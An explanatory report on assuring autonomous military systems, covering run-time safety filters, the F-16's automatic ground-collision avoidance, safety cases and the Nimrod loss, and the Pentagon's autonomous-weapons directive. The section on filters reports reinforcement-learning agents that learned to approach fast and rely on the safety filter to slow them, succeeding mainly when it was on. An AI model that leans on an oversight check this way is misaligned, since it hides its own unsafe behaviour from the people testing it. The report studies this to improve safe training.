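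The team also designed a prototype interface for operators. Operators can choose between networks trained for different priorities, such as saving time or fuel, and see the path each would probably take. The team had hoped to let operators change a network's priorities during a mission, but found the method for doing this too immature. Operators can also change the limits in the filter, rank the constraints by dragging tiles, or switch a constraint off. A timeline shows when the filter intervened and why. Operators can override the system with scripted commands.

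This gives operators control but makes safety depend on their settings. An operator who switches off the distance constraint to get a closer picture removes the protection against a collision, however well engineers verified the filter.

At the Local Intelligent Network of Collaborative Satellites (LINCS) laboratory, small drones flew simulated satellite orbits inside a cage. The team gave the controller first simulated data and then real data about the drones' positions, and it continued to perform its task within the safety constraints despite the disturbances. At Georgia Tech, people turned a test platform with a joystick while the filter kept a laser, which represented a sensor, out of a forbidden zone.

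Another test addressed the objection that correcting filters need too much computing power. This is a concern in space because processors that can survive radiation are often much slower than ordinary ones. On commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, the networks and most versions of the filter took well under 2 milliseconds to run, while the inspection system had at least 100 milliseconds between commands. The filter ran faster when the network's own commands were safe.

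None of this shows whether operators would use the system well. Hobbs and colleagues left operator studies to future work and planned one with experienced spacecraft operators. They based the interface on good practice from trust research, including the Army's transparency model. But the Army's experiments with RoboLeader showed that extra detail can make decisions worse, so following good practice does not establish that this interface calibrates trust.

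### Networks that learn to depend on the filter

The filter can also affect what a network learns. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) trained 880 software agents on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, and docking a spacecraft in two and in three dimensions. It repeated each training setup with ten random starting points, then tested the agents with the filter on and off. In some setups, the agent lost a little reward each time the filter intervened.

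The docking results below are for agents trained with one common learning method and a switching filter that simulated its backup.

| Task | Interventions penalised in training? | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, the agents trained without a penalty docked reliably only when the filter was on. They had probably learned to approach fast and let the filter slow them down, since they were not penalised when it intervened. Penalising interventions reduced the dependence but did not remove it. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did about equally well with and without the filter. The pendulum agents succeeded every time in all four conditions. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that training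 with a filter always carries some risk of dependence, and that chance affects which agents develop it.

A larger penalty might have worked better. Agents earned 1 point for docking and lost 0.001 points for each time step in which the filter intervened, so an agent that relied on the filter for 100 steps lost only a tenth of what it earned by docking. Hamilton and colleagues left testing the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

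A network's dependence on the filter matters even if operators intend to leave the filter on, because it removes a layer of protection. Suppose the filter fails in 1 approach out of 1,000, and the network would crash in 1 out of 100 without it. If these failures are independent, the spacecraft will crash about once in 100,000 approaches. A network that depends on the filter might crash in half of its approaches without it, which would raise the overall rate to 1 in 2,000. A test team that always left the filter on would not notice the difference.

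The most effective approach overall was to train without a filter and penalise agents for breaking the safety rules. This is practical in simulation, where a crash does no damage, and engineers can add the filter afterwards. On a real machine, the filter may have to be present during training, in which case Hamilton and colleagues recommend penalising the agent whenever the filter intervenes.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a result more favourable to training with a filter. Its controllers learned both what command to give and how long they could wait before giving the next one. With the filter and the penalty, the controller for a simulated four-rotor drone needed to give a command every 0.28 seconds on average, compared with every 0.22 seconds without them. But the experiment removed both together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

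### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best evidence from operational use comes from a system whose unverified controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. Pilots fly working aircraft into the ground when they become disoriented or pass out because a hard turn drains blood from the brain. Warnings had not solved the problem, since an unconscious pilot can't respond to them.

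Auto GCAS is a switching filter with a single backup manoeuvre. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the manoeuvre began now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety margin. If the path would touch the margin, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.

The designers took care that the automatic recovery would not begin too early. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they reached their comfort limit, and then rated their anxiety and the timing. The designers concluded from this that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 460 miles per hour, an aircraft travels about 300 metres in that time.

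The system's requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. Although the system is meant to avoid collisions, Hobbs and colleagues say in their tutorial that this order was critical to its acceptance. The system does not act during landing or refuelling, for example, and pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller safety margin for low flying or turn the system off.

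In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* gave an earlier count of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The laboratory helped to develop the system, and any count of saves depends on judging what would otherwise have happened, though that judgement seems fairly safe in a case like the Arizona dive.

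The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, an estimate based on applying the design to past accidents rather than on its record in service. Air Combat Command reports that the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 development test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were representative, testers could be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 560 recoveries. The Air Force had installed it on more than 600 F-16s by 2016, and the technology moved to the F-35 in 2019. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that technicians were still maintaining it on F-16s in March 2026.

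### Why pilots came to trust it

The system had been in development since at least 1983 and met "fierce resistance" from pilots, according to slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021). Joseph Lyons, who studied pilots' trust in the system for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that they initially "did not really like" a system that takes full control of their aircraft.

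*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 15 test pilots who had extensive experience with the system. The pilots said they trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its high reliability in tests and its recovery manoeuvre, which matches what pilots learn to do themselves. Two arrow-shaped marks on the cockpit display move towards each other as a recovery approaches, and the pilots said this helped them anticipate it.

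The importance of false alarms helps explain the ranking of the requirements. One pilot said a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Making the system slightly more cautious might therefore save fewer lives, because it would not prevent collisions once turned off.

Fifteen interviews can reveal reasons for trust but not how common those reasons are in ordinary squadrons. Later research interviewed and surveyed pilots in those squadrons. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported the first year of interviews with F-16 pilots. The longer field study took researchers to bases in Alaska, Italy and South Korea, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* used survey answers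 from 142 operational F-16 pilots to model acceptance of the system. The survey linked their trust to personal factors, what they had learned about the system and their situation.

Only about 12% of the surveyed pilots (roughly 17 people) said the system had ever activated for them. The others must have formed their opinions from training, the display and what they had heard, so their trust is weak evidence of how well the system performs. The flight tests and the record of saves are much better evidence.

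Lyons and colleagues also worried that pilots might trust the system too much. Pilots who believe it will always save them might fly more aggressively, and could use the marks on the display to judge how close to the ground they can go. Interviews are a poor way to detect this because few pilots would volunteer that they had become reckless. Flight records could show whether pilots fly lower with the system on and how often they turn it off.

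### What a safety filter cannot do without

A filter needs a definition of safety that a computer can check. "Do not hit the ground" is a good one because the Air Force has maps of the ground, yet even Auto GCAS needed exceptions for landing and refuelling. Designers would find it much harder to write a formula for whether a vehicle is frightening pedestrians or a target is a civilian, and a filter does not protect against harms they leave out of the definition.

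The filter also needs accurate information. Hobbs and colleagues warn that if an F-16's navigation sensors failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its supporting equipment and does not act if it finds a fault, which prevents a dangerous recovery but leaves the pilot unprotected.

Learned perception makes this problem worse. Suppose the robot in the earlier example gets its distance from a neural network, which reports 10 metres when the true distance is 6. The filter will allow 5 metres per second, although the correct limit is 3. The designers could give the filter a separate sensor. They could also subtract the largest expected error, here 4 metres, from each reading, but they would need to know how large the errors can get, which is hard to establish for images, as discussed in the previous section.

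Errors in the model of the machine have a similar effect. The vehicle that needs 8 metres to stop from 4 metres per second would need 16 on a wet road that halved its braking. Engineers can design the filter for the worst conditions they expect, but it will then also slow the vehicle on dry roads.

Run-time assurance also requires a safe backup. A ground vehicle can often stop, an aircraft can circle, and a satellite can enter an orbit around its neighbour that needs no fuel and avoids a collision. The backup controller can sometimes be complex software, because if the monitor has already checked a complete escape path, the machine can follow it even when the controller fails to find a new one. But some situations have no safe option. Stopping under fire may put a vehicle in more danger than moving, and a triage system that makes no decision leaves a patient waiting.

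Constraints can also conflict, as when an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, so it might avoid the ground by leaving the airspace. A combined design could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both constraints, but it would cost much more to develop, and sometimes no such manoeuvre exists. The STARS interface lets operators rank the constraints for such cases, so someone must decide in advance which constraint the satellite should violate.

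Engineers must be able to verify the software that does all this, or they will have moved the problem from the network to the filter. Hobbs and colleagues ask, "who checks the checker?" Supporters of Simplex answer that the switch and the backup should be simple enough to check thoroughly, as with the F-16's single manoeuvre. Every extra constraint, exception and operator setting makes that harder.

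## Assurance cases: arguing that a system is acceptable

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the argument is about safety. Proofs, test results and safety filters each cover only part of what a vehicle does, and the official who approves it has to judge them together. An assurance case is one way to give an authority the justified confidence that Tate's definition of assurance requires.

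An assurance case makes a claim, such as that a vehicle will stop for people on the road. It presents evidence, such as test results, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. It also states its assumptions, which are accepted as true without being shown in the case. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates Britain's military aircraft, says that people often neglect the argument. They compile test reports and leave the reader to work out what the reports establish.

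### A small case for a supply vehicle

Suppose an army wants a driverless vehicle to carry supplies along a fenced road from a depot to a camp, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 10 metres per second. The top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe for this use. The camp's commander decides what "acceptably" means because the commander will be accountable for the risk. The commander has agreed to accept the risk that remains if three sub-claims are true.

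| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects people from at least 15 metres away and misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 staged encounters without a miss | The people in the tests looked and moved like those who use the road |
| It can stop within 15 metres | Brake tests from top speed, in which it never needed more than 10 metres | It brakes as well in service as it did in the tests |
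| If its camera or main computer fails, it stops by itself | A proof that the backup mechanism applies the brakes, and 100 staged faults in which it did | No single fault disables both the computer and the backup |

The argument is that the vehicle can hit someone only if it fails to detect them, cannot stop in time or keeps driving after a fault. That is true only if nobody steps onto the road less than 15 metres ahead, so the argument includes this as an assumption, justified by the fence.

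A soldier from the supply unit then asks what the vehicle was carrying during the brake tests and learns that it was empty. With a full load, the brakes can slow it by only 3 metres per second every second instead of 5, so from top speed it needs 10²/(2 × 3) ≈ 16.7 metres to stop. The second sub-claim is false, and the top claim no longer follows, even though every test result in the case is accurate. The engineers could lower the speed limit to 8 metres per second, from which a loaded vehicle should stop in 10.7 metres, and repeat the brake tests with a full load.

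The commander started with a vague question about whether to trust the vehicle and now has several testable ones, such as how often it misses a person and what its stopping distance is with a full load. Other audiences would need different questions. If the road ran through a town, the local authority would want to know about children running out from between parked cars, a hazard the engineers could leave out because of the fence.

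### How British defence came to require safety cases

Britain first required safety cases in the nuclear industry, under a 1965 law. Other industries mostly followed specific rules that governments had written after accidents, and these rules could not keep up with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set goals instead and left each organisation to work out how to meet them. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry led to regulations requiring safety cases offshore.

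The armed forces adopted the same approach. Defence Standard 00-56 requires a safety case to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. Regulations extended the requirement to military aircraft in September 2002. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's guidance for equipment projects, still uses this definition. The ministry's *JSP815 Element 4* (2026) requires only a five-step risk assessment for an ordinary workplace activity, but the ministry requires a safety case for complex systems such as aircraft and ships, where risks can combine.

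In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a separate case for their own part. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because commercial flying takes place in stable, well-understood conditions. A military aircraft may get a new task in a new country at short notice, so British forces cover the aircraft, its crew and its operating environment in a single case.

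### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the causes and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, run back along the fuselage and leaked into a bay that contained a pipe carrying very hot air. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic system to put it out.

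BAE Systems (the manufacturer) and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team had spent nearly four years and more than £400,000 on the aircraft's safety case, according to an extract from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems had listed the danger of fire from the hot pipe as Hazard H73 but had not properly assessed it, and the case missed the overflow route altogether.

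Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, in which Haddon-Cave describes how hazard H73 passed the safety checks. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including H73, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many there were. The ministry's team later classed H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

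The Military Aviation Authority's manual compares the case with the real aircraft, and some of the errors were basic.

| What the authors wrote | What was true |
|---|---|
| The bay had systems to detect and put out a fire | It had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the outside of the pipe cooler | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some sections had none |
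| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 leaks from couplings in 1988 |

Crews and mechanics could probably have corrected most of these errors. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped to write the case, and very few people there knew it existed, Haddon-Cave said in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The full version could be opened on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

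Haddon-Cave judged that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. But the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, and the Nimrods had been flying more demanding operations since the late 1990s. Much of the 30-year record therefore came from aircraft that differed from XV230 or flew less demanding operations, which made it weak evidence that XV230 was safe. Flight hours with one version of a neural network are similarly weak evidence about the next version.

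He still wanted to keep safety cases because he believed a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, with a major role for crews and mechanics, and call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. Ministers accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to a press statement by Haddon-Cave (2009), and created the independent regulator that became the Military Aviation Authority. The new name was not widely adopted, and the authority's manual still calls them safety cases.

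### Dynamic assurance cases

Engineers have since applied assurance cases to autonomous systems, partly because detailed rules for such systems often do not exist yet. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) reports that engineers have already used safety cases to satisfy regulators about new kinds of drone operation. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 workshop where six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed what they would expect in a case for an inspection robot. They wanted explicit assumptions, an account of what the robot does when something fails, and proof that operators can intervene. One group noted that a robot beside a railway has to cope with trespassers, which people often do better.

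Learned components make it harder to keep an assurance case accurate. The Nimrod's insulation deteriorated over years, but a change in the light can make a neural network that processes camera images unreliable within minutes. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) explains that a traditional case is static. Its writers establish enough confidence for an official to approve the system and do not expect to revise the argument often. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program therefore funded work on dynamic assurance cases, in which software recalculates confidence in some of the claims while the machine is operating.

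*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* gives a numerical example using a simulation of the taxiing aircraft. The claim is that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the runway's centreline. A statistical model uses the camera image, the network's estimates of position and heading, and the reading of a monitor that detects unfamiliar images to calculate the probability that the claim is true and to forecast that probability about two seconds ahead. The researchers chose this period because of how quickly the aircraft could leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit.

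In one test, the model was about 95% confident that the aircraft was within the limit. The claim no longer holds once the model calculates at least a 30% chance that the aircraft is outside it. The system uses the result to decide whether to continue, slow down or stop. The researchers and their industrial partners chose 30% by judgement, to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it too often. If the only options were stopping and continuing, that threshold would make sense when missing a violation is a little more than twice as bad as stopping unnecessarily (0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3). That ratio seems reasonable for an aircraft that has drifted 2 metres, but using it at the edge of the runway would be reckless.

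The researchers also tested the model in conditions that neither it nor the network had encountered. At 12:15 on an overcast day, a network trained in clear weather recognised only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was beyond the limit, while the model recognised 99%. However, the model wrongly withdrew the claim in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was within the limit, which the network never did. Even on a clear day, at 11:45, the model missed 20% of the violations, though the network missed 80%. The model also contains 280 decision trees trained on data, so it needs assurance of its own.

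Only the numbers change during a mission. The researchers think people should revise the written argument between missions, because its main purpose is to convince people. *ENTRUST*, a method for software that reconfigures itself, also updates the argument while the system is running. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) describes an uncrewed underwater vehicle that chooses a new combination of sensors and speed. Software checks the combination against the vehicle's requirements and inserts the result into an argument that engineers had left partly blank. This keeps the evidence current, but the software can check only the requirements that somebody wrote down.

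### Objections and proposed remedies

People who write an assurance case usually want to conclude that the system is acceptable. Engineers may finish a design, discover that it does not quite work as intended, and then assemble the best argument they can from the evidence they have. The safety researcher Tim Kelly called the result an "apologetic safety case". Haddon-Cave, who had seen safety case diagrams that were yards long, warned that diagrams can also encourage this kind of argument, because people start with the goal of showing that the system is safe and draw boxes underneath to support it.

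One remedy is to record counter-arguments, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and the answer to each. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) sets the demanding standard that the argument be "indefeasible", which roughly means that no credible new information would overturn it. The question about the supply vehicle's load is a counter-argument that succeeded. If someone had questioned whether the Nimrod's bay contained a fire-suppression system, a mechanic could have checked.

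That is a good reason to expect counter-arguments to help, but it does not show how many faults people would find by writing them. Authors can also choose objections that are easy to answer. Researchers could test the remedy by planting known errors in several cases and asking some teams to write counter-arguments and others to review the cases in the usual way. They would then count the errors each team found and the correct claims it rejected.

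Confidence figures can also mislead. If confidence in each of the supply vehicle's three sub-claims is 95%, confidence that all three are true could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how the possible errors are related. That range doesn't account for a danger that nobody listed, such as a gap in the fence. A calculation based on the Nimrod case would have used the estimate of one leak in a million hours, and the precision of that figure would have made the result look more reliable than it was.

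*I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) warns that calculated confidence may not reflect real conditions, particularly when a system in operation lacks the evidence its designers expected. Some methods also produce numbers that are not ordinary probabilities. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) raise confidence in a construction-cone detector while no violations occur and cut it promptly when one does. They chose a fast response over an exact statistical update. That makes sense for a warning signal, but an official should not read 90% on such a scale as a 90% chance of safety. The best check is to compare the numbers with observed outcomes, as the taxiing researchers did.

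Reviewers also depend on the developer, who usually holds the test data and knows the system best. Formal independence does not solve this, since QinetiQ was the Nimrod's independent adviser. Haddon-Cave also quoted evidence from an earlier rail inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening in practice. The Military Aviation Authority is organisationally separate from the people who prepare the arguments, and its manual calls for reviewers with the skill to challenge them. Reviewers of a learning-enabled system would also need access to the trained network and time to run their own tests. Haddon-Cave's advice to write cases in-house is harder to follow for such a system, because a squadron knows how it uses a vehicle but may know little about how the supplier trained the vehicle's detector.

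Finally, a case can be too long to use and out of date by the time someone needs it. Haddon-Cave wanted cases to be succinct, easy to understand and current throughout an aircraft's life. The Military Aviation Authority separates the full case, with all its evidence, from a short summary report. It also treats upkeep as evidence. A pilot's logbook supports the claim that the pilot has flown recently only if someone checks it, so the case also needs evidence of monthly checks. A case for a learned component would similarly need evidence that someone reviews the case whenever engineers retrain the network.

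After Nimrod, the authority's audits found that safety cases were still often poorly understood, and according to its manual, too many were collections of evidence with no argument connecting them. The audits are evidence that an independent regulator can find bad cases, but also that bad cases continued after the reforms. *Safety Cases* examines which research methods could establish whether safety cases work and are worth their cost. Accident rates alone would be a poor measure, because serious military accidents are rare and forces change their aircraft, training and missions at the same time as their safety cases.

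## Trust as official permission to use a system

An assurance case has no effect until someone with authority accepts it. Trust then becomes a decision by a named official, who permits a stated use of the system and answers for the result. The official may never have seen the system and has to rely on evidence that other people collected, so the rules about that evidence matter as much as the official's judgement.

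### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its rules for autonomous weapons, in 2012. The version that took effect in January 2023, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

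Suppose the Air Force wants a drone that circles over enemy territory, looks for air-defence radars and dives into any it finds. Israel's Harpy drone could do this in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Such a drone is autonomous because the operator chooses the area but not the radar. It would be semi-autonomous if the operator picked out each radar first.

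An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is too general to qualify. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a swarm of drones is sent to attack a formation that scatters before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks.

The design of both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. The directive does not define "appropriate". In 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. The omission is reasonable, since a weapon that shoots down missiles at sea needs less supervision than one that attacks vehicles in a town. But without a definition, the officials who review a weapon must decide what the main requirement means.

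The testing requirements are more concrete. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. For the radar drone, that would include decoys and crews who switch their radars off. The drone must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, break off, or request the operator's input. Testing and training together must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, which is close to Tate's definition of assurance. The directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence. It calls for failures to be reduced to "acceptable levels" and makes one senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds.

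Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. For the radar drone, the process would go as follows:

1. Before formal development, two undersecretaries of defense (for policy and for research) and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design. They check how it allows for human judgement, how it accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and whether there are plans for testing. They also need a preliminary legal review.
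2. The Air Force develops and tests the drone.
3. Before the drone enters service, the undersecretary for acquisition takes the research undersecretary's place in a second review. The three officials check the test results, the training, the operator's controls and a completed legal review. They also check that someone will monitor changes in the drone's surroundings, data and use.
4. If the Air Force later changes the drone so much that it falls outside what the officials approved, both reviews start again.

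If the Air Force added rocket launchers to the drone's targets, it would clearly need a new review. It is less clear whether retraining the drone's neural network on more pictures of the same radars would require one, because the directive refers to algorithms that "substantially differ" without specifying how to measure the difference. In the taxiing study, retraining a network to fix one known fault made it worse overall, so a change that looks minor can have a large effect. The directive partly addresses this by requiring tests after any change to confirm that safety features still work, even if no new review is necessary.

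### What the directive leaves out

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, by engaging equipment such as incoming missiles
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming

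The exemptions for defence make sense because an incoming missile leaves little time to decide. However, the Patriot losses showed that defensive weapons can be unsafe. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and officials must document why a weapon is exempt.

The directive does not apply at all to unarmed vehicles, cyber tools or anything else that is not a weapon. The driverless supply truck, the triage algorithm and the network-defence agents in earlier sections would need permission under other rules. The directive also omits software that recommends targets, which is more controversial. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. This seems right where the person who launches the missile has no practical way to check the software's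 choice.

The public cannot tell how strictly officials apply the review, including whether they reject many weapons or approve everything they receive. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, and DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the department was still sharing little information.

### How the 2023 version differs from the first

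Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the update did not change the approval requirements. A new working group would assemble the information, but senior officials would still make the decisions. His summary of the main process is fair, but the update differs in some ways from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

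| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Military reviewer | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Vice Chairman |
| What testing and training must do | "Ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| After initial operational testing | Retest the system after changes | Also monitor whether changes in its surroundings call for more tests |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised weapons protecting crewed bases and platforms, if they do not select humans as targets | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles, but only against equipment |
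| AI | No separate requirements | Must follow the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, and testers must confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such limit in the waiver clause |

No test can ensure how a weapon will behave in war, so "sufficient confidence" is a more realistic standard than "ensure", though it may look weaker. The monitoring requirement is an improvement, especially for weapons that contain neural networks.

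In both the 2012 and 2023 texts, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The 2012 text explicitly said that a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review, and the 2023 waiver clause does not. The waiver is probably less alarming than this omission makes it look, because another part of the 2023 text requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews, and the waiver does not apply to that part. The 2026 defence act also requires the Pentagon to tell congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason for it, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws.

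### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interpreted the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

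The update was due by 3 September 2026. It was still pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published any new text by early December. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what has changed, or whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or finished the update without releasing it.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the update has to achieve. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It gives defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and asks for plans that include an AI test range. These aims are compatible if the Pentagon removes duplicate paperwork, but not if it treats testing as an unnecessary barrier.

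Reviewing the directive every year is sensible because AI changes much faster than the directive has. But a weapon can take longer than a year to develop, so it might have to meet one version of the rules at its first review and another at its second. The Pentagon would need to specify which changes apply to weapons already in development.

### Who can switch a system off

The memorandum also covers the companies that supply AI. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

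This followed a dispute over who decides how the military may use a commercial model. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

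A good military argument for the restriction on vendors is that a commander cannot plan around a system that its supplier might switch off during a battle. The part about modifications also has a good safety argument behind it, because if a supplier replaces a model overnight, the official's permission still rests on evidence about the old one.

But a supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous fault. Suppose a company learns from its other customers that its vehicle detector mistakes ambulances for trucks in heavy rain. If it cannot disable the detector, it has to warn the Pentagon and wait for an official to act. That is acceptable only if someone there can understand the warning and has the authority to suspend the system within hours. A contract could require the company to report serious faults immediately and could name the officer who must respond, so that the government keeps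 control of the system and still learns what the company knows.

### Fewer testers and new managers

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of their developers. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the director's office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. The administration's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, as Liang reports.

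The office's oversight list held between 237 and 266 programs from 2021 to 2024, then shrank sharply in a single year. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some programs were removed because they had finished testing or been cancelled. The office judged that others no longer needed oversight. But the remaining staff told GAO that they were responsible for more weapons, often outside their expertise. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", though it did not report a confirmed case.

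These cuts matter for Directive 3000.09 because the 2023 version gives the office a larger role in retesting. The 2012 version required tests of every new operating state, and the office decided only whether a change called for retesting the whole system. The 2023 version also makes tests of new operating states subject to the office's direction. The armed services must still test changes themselves, but they also want the weapon, and part of the office's job was to check their work.

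The Pentagon has been creating new managers for autonomous systems. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth ordered a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations.

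A single command could make responsibility clearer than when every service runs its own drone projects. But the plan is to give it "service-like authorities", which could make it responsible for both acquiring and using autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, the services are responsible for testing a weapon, and combatant commanders are responsible for not using it outside its approval. Special Operations Command already has both responsibilities, but combining them makes an independent tester more important. The new command's approved mission, as described in the memo, is to rapidly build and sustain cost-effective unmanned capabilities. Creating the command requires legislation, although according to the memo Hegseth can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not act.

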